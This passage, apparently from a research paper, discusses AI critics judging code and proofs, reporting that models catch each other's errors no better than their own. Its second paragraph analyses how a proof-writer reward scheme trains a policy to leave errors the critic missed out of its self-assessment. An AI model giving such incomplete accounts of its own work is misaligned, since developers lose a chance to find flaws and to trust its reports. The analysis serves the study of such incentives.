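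The two models judged each other's programs no better than their own, and all four combinations scored between 59% and 64%. The errors of strong models therefore seem hard for either judge to notice, whoever wrote the code, although the comparison was too small to rule out that models have some extra difficulty judging their own work. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results. For errors like these, running more tests will probably help more than switching to another critic of similar strength.

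A shared blind spot can also train the policy to leave errors out of its assessment of its own work. Shao and colleagues' proof writer has to assess its own proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the critic's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. The assessment scores well only if it agrees with the critic. If a proof has a fatal gap and the critic finds it, the policy earns up to 0.24 for reporting the gap and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct. If the critic misses the gap, the policy earns 0.76 for reporting it and up to 1 for claiming that the proof is correct. Training then rewards the policy for leaving out the error that the critic missed, so the developer loses a second chance to find it.
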